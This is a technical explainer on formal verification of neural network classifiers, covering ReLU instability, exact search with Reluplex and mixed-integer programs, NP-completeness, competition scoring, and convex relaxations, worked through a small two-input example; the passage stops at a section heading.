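# Convex relaxation in neural network verification: why large classifiers need it, and what is lost without exact adversarial examples

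## What verifying a classifier means, and why it is hard

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, and the usual requirement is that no small change to an image changes its predicted class. Exact methods can decide whether a network meets this requirement, but their running time may grow exponentially with the size of the network. Verifiers of large networks therefore rely on convex relaxation, which replaces each nonlinear step of the network with a simpler convex set that contains it and computes a bound instead of the exact answer. If the bound is too weak, the verifier often has neither a proof nor an example of failure.

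Aviation researchers began asking for rigorous checks on neural networks in the early 2000s, according to *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025), a survey of optimisation methods for neural networks. Interest widened in 2014 and 2015, when two groups showed that small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make an otherwise accurate classifier fail. In the survey's example, MobileNetV2, a standard image classifier, labels a photograph of a dog "Siberian husky", but labels it "wallaby" after a small targeted change to the pixels.

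### Scores, margins and perturbation regions

A classifier takes an input x (for an image, a list of pixel values) and computes a score for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. If y is the correct class, the margin at x is the score of y minus the highest score of any other class:

m(x) = s_y(x) − max s_k(x), the maximum running over all classes k other than y.

The prediction is right when the margin is positive. Computing the margin only requires subtracting scores, so a verifier can treat it as part of the network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), for instance, adds one more linear layer that outputs the score differences.

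The perturbation region is the set of inputs that an adversary may use. It usually contains every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most some number ε, so it is a box with one dimension per pixel. For MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, the box has 784 dimensions. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 lets every pixel shift by up to a tenth of its full range. An adversarial example, or counterexample, is an input in this region that the network misclassifies. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of methods that certify robustness, assumes the strongest kind of adversary, who knows the architecture and every parameter of the network.

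Verifying the classifier on one image means proving that the margin stays positive over the whole region. *FAME* (2026) gives the example of an MNIST image of a 7, where the property holds if the score for "7" provably exceeds the other nine scores for every image in the region. The network is robust at that image if and only if the smallest margin in the region, written m\* in the formulas below, is above zero. Verification is therefore a minimisation problem, or for ten digits nine such problems, one for each wrong class.

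### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each free to vary between −1 and 1. One can think of the original input as (0, 0) and of ε as 1. The correct class has the constant score c. The only other class has a score built from two ReLUs, where ReLU(z) = max(0, z) is the most common activation function in current networks: it passes positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The margin is

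m = c − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

Each ReLU either passes its input or outputs zero, which makes four cases.

| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | Margin | Smallest margin | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | c − 2·x1 | c − 2 | the edge x1 = 1, without its corners |
| positive | zero or less | c − x1 − x2 | c − 2 | the corner (1, 1) |
| zero or less | positive | c − x1 + x2 | c − 2 | the corner (1, −1) |
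| zero or less | zero or less | c | c | everywhere in this case |

The two ReLUs sum to at most 2, so the smallest margin is c − 2. With c = 2.5 it is 0.5 and the network is safe. With c = 1.5 it is −0.5, and the input (1, 0) is one of many adversarial examples. Both versions classify the original input (0, 0) correctly, with margins of 2.5 and 1.5, so testing only that input would not show that the second network is unsafe.

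Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) construct networks of this form in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* to test verifiers on problems with a known answer. They hold the score of the correct class constant and give each rival class a sum of ReLUs with nonnegative weights, minus a constant. Such a sum is convex, so the margin is concave and reaches its minimum over a box at a corner. On the small network, the margin is c − 2 at the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1) and c at the corners (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), which matches the table.

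Checking only the corners of the box does not work for trained image classifiers. Troxell and colleagues can check every corner because they let the scores depend on a limited set of input coordinates, whereas the box around an MNIST image has 2^784 corners, roughly 10^236. A trained network also mixes positive and negative weights over several layers, so its margin need not be concave and may well be smallest inside the box.

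### Attacks and bounds

An attack can search for misclassified inputs with little computation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at some point in the perturbation region and computes which way to change each pixel to reduce the margin. It takes a small step that way, moves any pixel that has left the region back inside, and repeats. If the search reaches a point where the margin is negative, that point proves the network is not robust in the region, because anyone can run the network on that input and see the wrong class.

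A failed search does not show that no adversarial example exists. In the unsafe small network, with c = 1.5, PGD started at (−0.5, 0.1) never moves. Both ReLUs output zero there and at all nearby points, so the margin is flat at 1.5 and the gradient is zero. Yet a good part of the square, including the whole edge x1 = 1, consists of adversarial examples. The flat part takes up a quarter of the square, so with two inputs, a few restarts from random points solve the problem. With hundreds of inputs and thousands of ReLUs, no number of failed starts shows that the next one would fail too.

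On real networks, strong gradient-based attacks can miss adversarial examples that verifiers find. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) compared a verifier called ReluVal with one such attack, Carlini–Wagner, on networks for aircraft collision avoidance. ReluVal found on average 50% more adversarial examples. The paper suggests that the choice of starting point likely influences whether such an attack succeeds. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) likewise found more adversarial examples with an exact method than with a strong gradient attack, on classifiers of digits and of small colour photographs. It also notes that researchers have repeatedly published defences that withstood existing attacks but were then defeated by a new class of attack.

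A proof has to approach the minimum from the other side. An attack that reaches some point x′ shows that the smallest margin is at most m(x′). A verifier instead computes a number L that it can guarantee to lie at or below the smallest margin, so that

L ≤ m\* ≤ m(x′).

If L is above zero, every margin in the region is positive, so no attack within the region can succeed, including attacks not yet invented. L does not have to be close to the smallest margin to prove this. On the small network with c = 2.5, the smallest margin is 0.5, but a guaranteed bound of 0.01 would also prove safety.

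A lower bound L at or below zero doesn't by itself show whether the network is safe. If L is −0.3, the smallest margin could be 0.5, which is safe, or −0.2, which is unsafe. A convex relaxation can give such a bound even for the small network with c = 2.5, which the table shows to be safe.

### Two cases for every unstable ReLU

Hand calculation worked on the small network because it has only two ReLUs. For larger networks, the difficulty depends on how many ReLUs can switch between passing on their input and outputting zero. Suppose a ReLU's input always lies between l and u over the perturbation region. Tjeng and colleagues call the ReLU stably active if l is at least zero, since it then always passes on its input, and stably inactive if u is at most zero, since it then always outputs zero. Otherwise the ReLU is unstable, and a verifier must consider both cases.

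Both ReLUs of the small network are unstable, because x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each range from −2 to 2. Whether a ReLU is unstable depends on the input region as well as the network. If x1 varies only between 0.3 and 0.7, and x2 only between −0.2 and 0.2, then x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both stay between 0.1 and 0.9. Both ReLUs are then stably active and the margin is c − 2·x1 throughout the region, so its minimum is easy to compute. It is c − 1.4, at x1 = 0.7.

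Each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases, so k of them create up to 2^k patterns of active and inactive units. Within any one pattern the network is a linear function plus a constant, and finding the smallest margin is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. But 100 unstable ReLUs can create up to 2^100 patterns, about 1.3 × 10^30, and a computer solving a billion linear programs a second would need roughly 40 trillion years to go through them all. Tjeng and colleagues worked with networks of over 100,000 ReLUs, which was feasible partly because a large fraction were stable.

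The figure 2^k is an upper bound, because some patterns correspond to no input. Each ReLU in a first layer divides the input space along a hyperplane, which is a line when there are two inputs. Huchette and colleagues give an example with two inputs and three ReLUs, where three lines divide the plane into seven pieces, so one of the eight conceivable patterns never occurs. With two inputs and n ReLUs in a single layer, there are at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces. For 20 ReLUs that is 211, compared with more than a million conceivable patterns.

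This helps little for images, because the limit drops below 2^n only when the layer has more ReLUs than the image has pixels. Depth adds to the problem. The survey describes a network with one input between 0 and 1 and four ReLUs per layer, where each layer folds the previous layer's output into a zigzag. With L layers, the network's output has 4^L straight pieces, so ten layers, or forty ReLUs, produce over a million.

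Reaching that many pieces takes carefully chosen weights. With the random weights that training normally starts from, the average number of pieces along a line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of ReLUs, a result of Hanin and Rolnick that the survey reports. Worst-case counts therefore overstate how hard many actual networks are to verify, though the amount varies by network.

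The two cases of a ReLU also make the minimisation problem non-convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A ReLU maps −1 to 0 and 1 to 1, so its graph contains the points (−1, 0) and (1, 1). Their midpoint is (0, 0.5), which is not on the graph because ReLU(0) is 0. The allowed combinations of inputs and outputs form a bent line, and a network with many unstable ReLUs has many such bends.

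In a convex problem, any local minimum is also the global minimum, so a method that moves downhill can safely stop there. The small network lacks this property. In its flat quarter, the margin is c and no nearby point has a lower margin, but the true minimum of c − 2 lies on the other side of the square.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) traces the hardness of verification to this non-convexity. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Approximation is also hard. Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee, for every network, to prove safety up to even a fixed fraction of the radius that an exact method can prove. An efficient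 verifier may still do well on the networks people use, but nobody can guarantee this in advance.

### Verified, falsified, unknown

A verifier returns "verified" if it proves that the smallest margin is positive, "falsified" if it finds an adversarial example, and "unknown" if it does neither. Many tools return "unsat" for verified and "sat" for falsified because they pose the problem as a search for a counterexample. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) uses this formulation, in which the query is whether any input in the region violates the property. If the query is unsatisfiable, the property holds.

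A verifier is sound if it never returns "verified" when an adversarial example exists. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always returns "verified" or "falsified".

The scoring of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, reflects these distinctions. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers generally do not know the right answer, so when two tools give conflicting results, the tool that reports a violation must supply an input that the organisers can run.

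Even that check can be inexact, because computers round numbers. If c = 2.00005 in the small network, the smallest margin in exact arithmetic is 0.00005 and the network is safe, but a tool with slightly larger rounding errors might return (1, 0) as a counterexample. In 2026 the organisers required the submitted input to lie exactly within the allowed region, and recomputed the network's output with one fixed program. If that output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but its answer did not count against a rival that had claimed a proof, so both tools could receive points for contradictory answers. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, and note that the fixed program also rounds.

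Researchers summarise a verifier's results on a test set as certified accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves safe throughout the perturbation region. This is a lower limit on the share that is truly robust. Attacks provide an upper limit, since each successful attack shows that an input is not robust. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) gives an MNIST example in which the upper limit was 48%. One relaxation-based verifier certified 22% of the images on its own and 36% when combined with another that needs less computation, so the true share could be anywhere between 36% and 48%. Some of the images in that gap may be safe but have bounds too loose to prove it, and the verifier cannot identify which.

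A complete verifier would close the gap if it had unlimited time. The developers of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, describe it as sound, and as complete for ReLU networks "given enough time" (tool description in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The competition allows six hours for each set of problems, or an average of 3.6 minutes per problem for a set of 100. Tjeng and colleagues point out that under any such limit, a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one and leaves some questions open. Given more time, it can still answer more of them.

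## Exact search: collision-avoidance networks and small image classifiers

An early test of exact verification on real networks used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system gives one of five pieces of advice: turn left or right, each weakly or strongly, or "clear of conflict", which means that the aircraft can keep its course. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware. They then trained 45 neural networks, which take up less than 3 MB in total, to replace the table.

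Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks to run. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and outputs one score for each possible piece of advice. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score, whereas an image classifier chooses the class with the highest.

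Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but even that many cannot cover every combination of five continuous inputs.

### How Reluplex searches

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) adapts the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to networks with ReLUs. Simplex keeps a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound for every variable, along with the equations that link the variables. When a variable is outside its bounds, the algorithm changes another variable in the same equation that can still move within its own bounds. It continues until every variable is within its bounds, or until one is out of bounds and no variable linked to it can move to correct it, which means the problem has no solution.

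Simplex can handle the weighted sums in a network directly because they are linear equations, but a ReLU is not linear. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, its input z and its output a, and allows a to differ temporarily from the ReLU of z. It first repairs variables that are out of bounds, then repairs a mismatched ReLU by changing z to fit a or a to fit z. One repair may break something else, which the algorithm then has to repair.

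Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x and computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x when x lies between 0 and 1. Can any input in that range produce an output of at least 0.5? All values start at zero, and the search goes as follows:

1. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The output is the sum a1 + a2 of the two ReLU outputs, so a1 has to rise to 0.5.
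3. The first ReLU now has input 0 and output 0.5, a mismatch, so z1 rises to 0.5.
4. Since z1 equals x, x becomes 0.5.
5. Since z2 equals −x, z2 becomes −0.5. Its ReLU outputs zero, which is already the value of a2.

Everything now agrees, and x = 0.5 is an answer. Reluplex found it without considering the two cases of either ReLU separately.

Repairs can also repeat in a cycle. After five repairs to the same ReLU, Katz and colleagues' program splits the problem into two branches, one with z ≥ 0 and the other with z ≤ 0. That ReLU is linear within each branch.

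Splitting seldom has to cover every activation pattern. In the two-input network of the previous section, with c = 2.5, one split is enough to rule out all four. An adversarial example would need a1 + a2 to be at least 2.5. Each output can be as high as 2, so the bounds alone do not rule this out. Suppose the algorithm splits on the first ReLU. If it is inactive, a1 is zero and a2 is at most 2, so the sum is too small. If it is active, a1 is still at most 2, so a2 must be at least 0.5, which means that the second ReLU is active too. The sum is then 2·x1, which is at most 2 and so cannot reach 2.5.

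On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs fixed all the others. Reluplex also traces each contradiction to the split that caused it, so if the fifth of eight nested splits causes a contradiction, it can undo the last three at once.

### Seconds to days

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems, all with solutions, with a limit of four hours per problem. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three in a second each and ran out of time whenever it had to split cases. The researchers also tried four SMT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula containing arithmetic can be true. Two solved two problems each, and the other two solved none.

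They then checked ten properties that the ACAS Xu networks ought to have.

| Property | Networks | Answer | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | 45 | proven for 41, timeout for 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | proven for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
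| Other aircraft directly ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proven | 7.8 hours |
| Other aircraft directly ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proven | 3.5 hours |
| Other aircraft near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proven | 5.4 hours |
| Other aircraft far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proven | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | |
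| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |
| Other aircraft near after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proven | 28 hours |
| Other aircraft far away after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | proven | 5.5 hours |

The 11-hour search found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. There had already been signs of the discrepancy in simulations, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address it. The 35 violations in the second row came from the networks' strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. A later review found this behaviour acceptable, but it still counted as a violation because a verifier can only check the property as written.

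Running time also grew quickly with the size of the input region. At one of five test points, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 in any input altered the advice, and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1. At another point, it found an adversarial example within 0.05 and proved that none existed within 0.025. Repeating such queries with radii in between can locate the nearest adversarial example as precisely as needed.

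Rounding errors could make these proofs wrong. Exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers. Every 5,000 simplex steps they measured the accumulated error, and if it exceeded one millionth, they recomputed the equations from the original ones. They acknowledge that these checks increase confidence but do not guarantee soundness.

### One binary variable per ReLU

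Gurobi did much better on image classifiers once Tjeng and colleagues gave it a more careful description of each ReLU. Suppose the input z of an unstable ReLU lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. They add a variable d that may only be 0 or 1, and require

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ z − l(1 − d), a ≤ u·d.

If d is 1, the third condition becomes a ≤ z. Combined with a ≥ z, this gives a = z, which is possible only when z is at least zero because a cannot be negative. If d is 0, the fourth condition becomes a ≤ 0, so a is zero, and a ≥ z then requires z to be at most zero. In each case the other upper limit on a has no effect because z stays between l and u. The four inequalities therefore describe the ReLU exactly. In the two-input network, where l is −2 and u is 2, z = 1 is possible only with d = 1 and a = 1, and z = −1 only with d = 0 and a = 0.

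Linear conditions combined with variables restricted to whole numbers form a mixed-integer program. A solver usually begins by letting every d take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an ordinary linear program whose solution bounds the smallest margin. If this bound is inconclusive, the solver fixes one d at 0 in one branch and at 1 in another, and solves a linear program for each.

The search is shorter when l and u are close to the true range of z. If the bounds show that a ReLU is stable, it needs no d. For the other ReLUs, narrower bounds give a tighter linear program. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic, which bounds a weighted sum by setting each term to its own worst value. This is quick but ignores that the terms depend on the same pixels, so the bounds become loose in deep layers. They use linear programming, which is slower, only to bound the ReLUs that interval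 arithmetic cannot show to be stable.

They tested each of these choices by removing it. On one classifier of handwritten digits, the full method took 3.5 seconds per image on average. When they computed l and u over all possible images instead of only the perturbation region, it took 58 seconds. When they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, it took 77 minutes, nearly all of it spent computing bounds. Katz and colleagues had used a single "very large" constant for every ReLU in their Gurobi test, which may partly explain why Gurobi ran out of time.

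On small digit classifiers, the mixed-integer method found the nearest adversarial example 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. On those networks, the best lower bound from an incomplete verifier was less than half the exact distance found by this search. Such a verifier would certify a network that is robust up to ε = 0.1 only up to about 0.05.

### Why training decided the solving time

Tjeng and colleagues then measured adversarial error, the share of test images for which the network misclassifies some input in the perturbation region. This includes images it misclassifies without any perturbation. When the solver could not finish an image within 20 minutes, they could give only a range for the error. The table gives their results for MNIST at ε = 0.1.

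| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs, average | Adversarial error | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | on a linear-programming bound | 4,804 | 121 | 4.38% | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | on PGD examples | 4,804 | 546 | 4.21–7.21% | 136 s |
| Larger convolutional | on a linear-programming bound | 48,064 | 312 | 2.73–2.74% | 46 s |
| Two hidden layers | on PGD examples | 400 | 55 | 9.74% | 3.7 s |
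| One hidden layer | on a semidefinite-programming bound | 500 | 298 | 14.36–30.81% | 312 s |

Solving time followed the number of unstable ReLUs much more closely than the total number. The network with 500 ReLUs took longer to verify than the one with 48,064, and one of the two small convolutional networks took almost forty times as long as the other, although they have the same architecture. Solving time also depended on how many wrong classes the solver could rule out in advance. It could rule out a wrong class whose highest possible score was below the lowest possible score of some other class, but for the 500-ReLU network it could rule out no classes.

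Training on a bound means adjusting the weights to lower a provable limit on the worst-case error, instead of training on adversarial examples found by an attack. All the robust training methods that Tjeng and colleagues studied produced many stable ReLUs, and they believe that training for robustness makes ReLUs more likely to be stable within each image's region. For the small network trained on a linear-programming bound, the solver settled more than 95% of images without branching on any ReLU. For its PGD-trained counterpart, the solver had to solve an average of 750 linear programs per image, and over 50,000 for the hardest.

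This advantage depends on the radius used in training. The first network was trained for ε = 0.1, and its number of unstable ReLUs rose sharply once ε exceeded 0.102. Weights near zero also slow the solver down. When Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of first-layer weights and 25% of second-layer weights to zero in the 500-ReLU network, its error on unchanged images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, while the share of images that hit the time limit fell from 16% to 3%.

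Under a time limit, an incomplete verifier can be a better choice than a complete one. On the original 500-ReLU network, an incomplete verifier based on the same kind of bound used in training proved safe 372 images that the mixed-integer solver could not finish in time.

The exact results also show how many vulnerable images attacks miss. On the small network trained on a linear-programming bound, PGD found adversarial examples for 4.11% of images, while 4.38% actually had them. The gap was much wider for a version trained and tested at ε = 0.4, where PGD found them for 39.22% of images and 48.98% had them. PGD missed most often when the nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the region of allowed perturbations. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a network could therefore be made to look robust under attack by pushing its adversarial examples towards that edge.

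Results were similar on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, for networks trained on a linear-programming bound. A network with 6,244 ReLUs had an adversarial error between 49.84% and 50.20% at ε = 2/255. The largest network in the study had 107,496 ReLUs and an adversarial error between 77.29% and 77.60% at ε = 8/255. Verifying it took only 15 seconds per image, but it misclassified 73% of the unchanged photographs, so the result is weak evidence that exact verification would work on an accurate network of that size.

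### Searching an image region in steps

In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) tried to search image regions exhaustively without solving for the whole network at once. They ran their tool, DLV, on networks with up to 138 million parameters. Pixels take whole-number values from 0 to 255, so any region around a digital image contains finitely many images, but far too many to test one by one in practice. At ε = 0.1, an MNIST pixel can have up to 51 values, which allows up to about 10^1339 images.

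DLV therefore moves through the region in fixed steps, which Huang and colleagues call manipulations. Each step raises or lowers some of the values by a set amount. A chain of steps from the original image to the edge of the region is a "ladder", and the program tests the class at each rung. The search is exhaustive if the ladders include every allowed step from every rung, the boxes between neighbouring rungs together cover the whole region, and the steps are small enough that whenever a box contains a misclassified point, at least one of its two rungs is also misclassified. Huang and colleagues call such steps minimal, and say that computing them is not practical.

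A small example in the DLV paper shows that larger steps can miss a change of class. A network with two inputs classifies points as above or below a curve. Around the point (3.59, 1.11), DLV took steps of size 1 in each direction. All nine points it tested had the same class, although the region contained points of the other class. DLV then carried the region and the steps into the first hidden layer, refined the steps there, and found a misclassified point. DLV can refine the steps again in each further layer, but the theory does not show that they become small enough unless they reach the smallest possible change to a pixel.

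The image experiments relied on further shortcuts. DLV changes only the neurons whose values lie furthest from the layer's average. For an MNIST network, this was at most 150 of the 21,632 values in the first hidden layer. For a large network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it was 20,000 of 3,211,264 values. DLV also treats separate features of an image as independent, so it can search them one at a time. On one photograph of a street sign, DLV found a change that made the network classify it as "bird house". On another, it found nothing after varying 20,000 values, which left more than 99% of the layer untested.

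Huang and colleagues describe their framework as guaranteed to find a misclassification if one exists, and the guarantee holds when its conditions are met. Katz and colleagues object that a "safe" answer assumes that the finite set of tested points represents the infinite region, and Tjeng and colleagues classify the method as incomplete. Later work found a way to meet the condition on step size. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the network's output can change as its input moves, can guarantee that steps are minimal. If the output cannot change much between two tested points, no misclassification can lie between them. The number of points to test remains a problem.

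### Writing a logic puzzle as a network

To prove that verification is NP-complete, Katz and colleagues rewrote 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, as a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". The task is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true.

Write true as 1 and false as 0, so that "not C" becomes 1 − C. For the clause "A or B or not C", let q = A + B + (1 − C) and compute

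1 − ReLU(1 − q).

If at least one part of the clause is true, q is at least 1, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the result is 1. If all three parts are false, q is 0 and the result is 0. The network adds the results for all m clauses, so its output equals m exactly when every clause is satisfied. Asking whether any input makes the network output m is therefore the same as asking whether all the clauses can be satisfied at once. A verifier that answered such questions quickly for every network would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

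The encoding can indicate a solution where none exists, because a network accepts any real number as input. For example, the clauses "A or A or A" and "not A or not A or not A" contradict each other, but with A = 0.5, q is 1.5 in both and both produce 1. The proof therefore has to force each input to be 0 or 1.

Katz and colleagues added a pair of ReLUs to each input for this purpose, but the addition did not work. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that every input between 0 and 1 passes the test. They replaced it with

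ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues fixed the same flaw in a slightly different way in a later version of their paper.

NP-completeness also requires a quick way to check a proposed solution. Katz and colleagues proposed checking the adversarial input itself. Sälzer and Lange objected that no one had shown such an input can always be written with a manageable number of digits. They proposed checking the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs instead, since fixing the pattern leaves only a linear program. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reaches the same result by translating the network into a formula of linear arithmetic.

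In the repaired argument, the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number stays below a fixed limit, verification takes polynomial time. The problem remains NP-hard under some other restrictions. Sälzer and Lange prove this for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights take only three values (one positive, one negative and zero). *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) encodes a list of true-or-false values in a single input number, using the base-4 digits 1 for true and 3 for false, and proves that verification over such numbers is also NP-hard.

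If a network is unsafe, the ReLU pattern of one adversarial example is always short evidence of that. Proving that a network is safe may require ruling out exponentially many patterns, and most complexity theorists doubt that every safe network has a short proof.

### From five inputs to thousands of pixels

VNN-COMP 2026 still included the ACAS Xu networks. Ladner and colleagues report that the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, entered every category. It relies mainly on branch and bound with fast bounds, but for smaller networks it also uses a mixed-integer formulation with precomputed bounds on each neuron. Verifiers are now expected to run faster than in 2017, when Katz and colleagues' ten properties required 171 separate queries, one of which took 50 hours. The competition's six-hour limit for a set of problems would allow about two minutes for each of those queries.

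Success on ACAS Xu does not carry over to large image networks, partly because they have many more inputs. An ACAS Xu network has only five, so a verifier can split the input region into smaller boxes. Halving the range of every input gives 32 boxes, and many ReLUs that are unstable over the whole region become stable within a box. Halving the range of every pixel of an MNIST image would give 2^784 boxes, so for image networks the solver mostly has to split on ReLUs instead. Even the small PGD-trained classifier had 546 unstable ReLUs on average, more than the 300 that an ACAS Xu network has in total.

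Each linear program also grows with the network, and loose bounds in early layers make the bounds in later layers even looser. Ordinary training does not counter this. The only networks without robust training that Tjeng and colleagues tested had 40 and 60 ReLUs.

The solver needed only 15 seconds on their 107,496-ReLU network, even though about 1,900 ReLUs per image were still unstable, because it searched a tiny fraction of the roughly 2^1900 possible patterns. It did not branch at all for at least half the images, and it examined no more than three branches for 95% of them. The linear program with fractional values of d had already nearly settled the question, and the network had been trained to make this kind of bound succeed.

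## Bounding nonlinear layers with convex sets: Wong and Kolter's method

A verifier can also stop after the first linear program of the mixed-integer search, in which each binary variable d may take any value between 0 and 1. It is then no longer complete, but its lower bound on the margin is still valid. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, computed such a bound without a linear-programming solver, fast enough to use it in training. The polytope is the set of outputs the network could produce if each ReLU could take any value in a convex set around its graph. It contains every output the real network can produce within the perturbation region, so a property that holds for the whole set holds for the network.

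### From the binary variable to a triangle

The mixed-integer program describes an unstable ReLU by the four conditions given earlier,

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ z − l(1 − d), a ≤ u·d,

with d equal to 0 or 1. Now let d take any value in between. For a given z, the third condition becomes stricter as d grows, because l is negative, while the fourth becomes looser. The largest possible a therefore occurs where the two limits are equal, which is at d = (z − l)/(u − l). This lies between 0 and 1 for every z between l and u. Substituting it leaves three conditions without d:

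a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

They enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph, because all three corners lie on the graph. For both ReLUs of the two-input network, l is −2 and u is 2, so the upper side of the triangle is the line a = z/2 + 1. At z = 0 the ReLU outputs 0, while the triangle allows any output from 0 to 1.

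The interval relaxation is cruder because it keeps only 0 ≤ a ≤ u and drops the connection between a and z. For l = −2 and u = 2, it replaces a triangle of area 2 with a rectangle of area 8.

### Three bounds on the small network

With triangles, finding the smallest margin of the two-input network becomes a linear program: minimise c − a1 − a2, where x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2, and each pair (z, a) lies in its triangle. Adding the two upper sides gives

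a1 + a2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4, because each ReLU can output 2 on its own. But the first outputs 2 only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1), so no input produces both, and the true maximum is 2.

| Method | Largest a1 + a2 | Margin bound, c = 3.2 | Margin bound, c = 2.5 | Margin bound, c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | −0.8 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
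| Triangles | 3 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Exact | 2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

With c = 3.2, the triangle relaxation proves the network safe, but interval bounds do not. With c = 2.5, the network is still safe, but neither method can prove it. Both give negative bounds, as they do for the unsafe network with c = 1.5, so a negative bound does not distinguish the two cases. For c = 2.5, a solver could return the point (1, 0) with both ReLU outputs at 1.5. The real outputs there are both 1 and the real margin is 0.5, so the point is a spurious counterexample, a problem discussed in a later section.

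The same looseness shrinks the radius a verifier can certify. If x1 and x2 vary by up to ε, the largest possible sum is 2ε, but the upper bound is 3ε with triangles and 4ε with intervals. With c = 1.5, the network is robust for every ε below 0.75, but the triangle bound proves this only below 0.5 and the interval bound only below 0.375.

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, used the same three constraints inside an exact search. Before fixing another ReLU as active or inactive, his program used a linear-programming solver to check whether the relaxed network still allowed a counterexample. The program also narrowed l and u before the search by adding the condition for a counterexample to the linear program, then minimising and maximising the value of every neuron.

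This is enough to verify the small network with c = 2.5. A counterexample would need a1 + a2 to be at least 2.5. The triangles limit this sum to x1 + 2, so x1 would have to be at least 0.5, and both z1 and z2 would then be at least −0.5. With l = −0.5 instead of −2, the upper side of each triangle drops to 0.8z + 0.4. The sum is then at most 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4, so no counterexample exists. The proof takes several linear programs instead of one, and on a network with thousands of neurons, solving two for each neuron takes a lot of computation.

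### Lower bounds without solving the program

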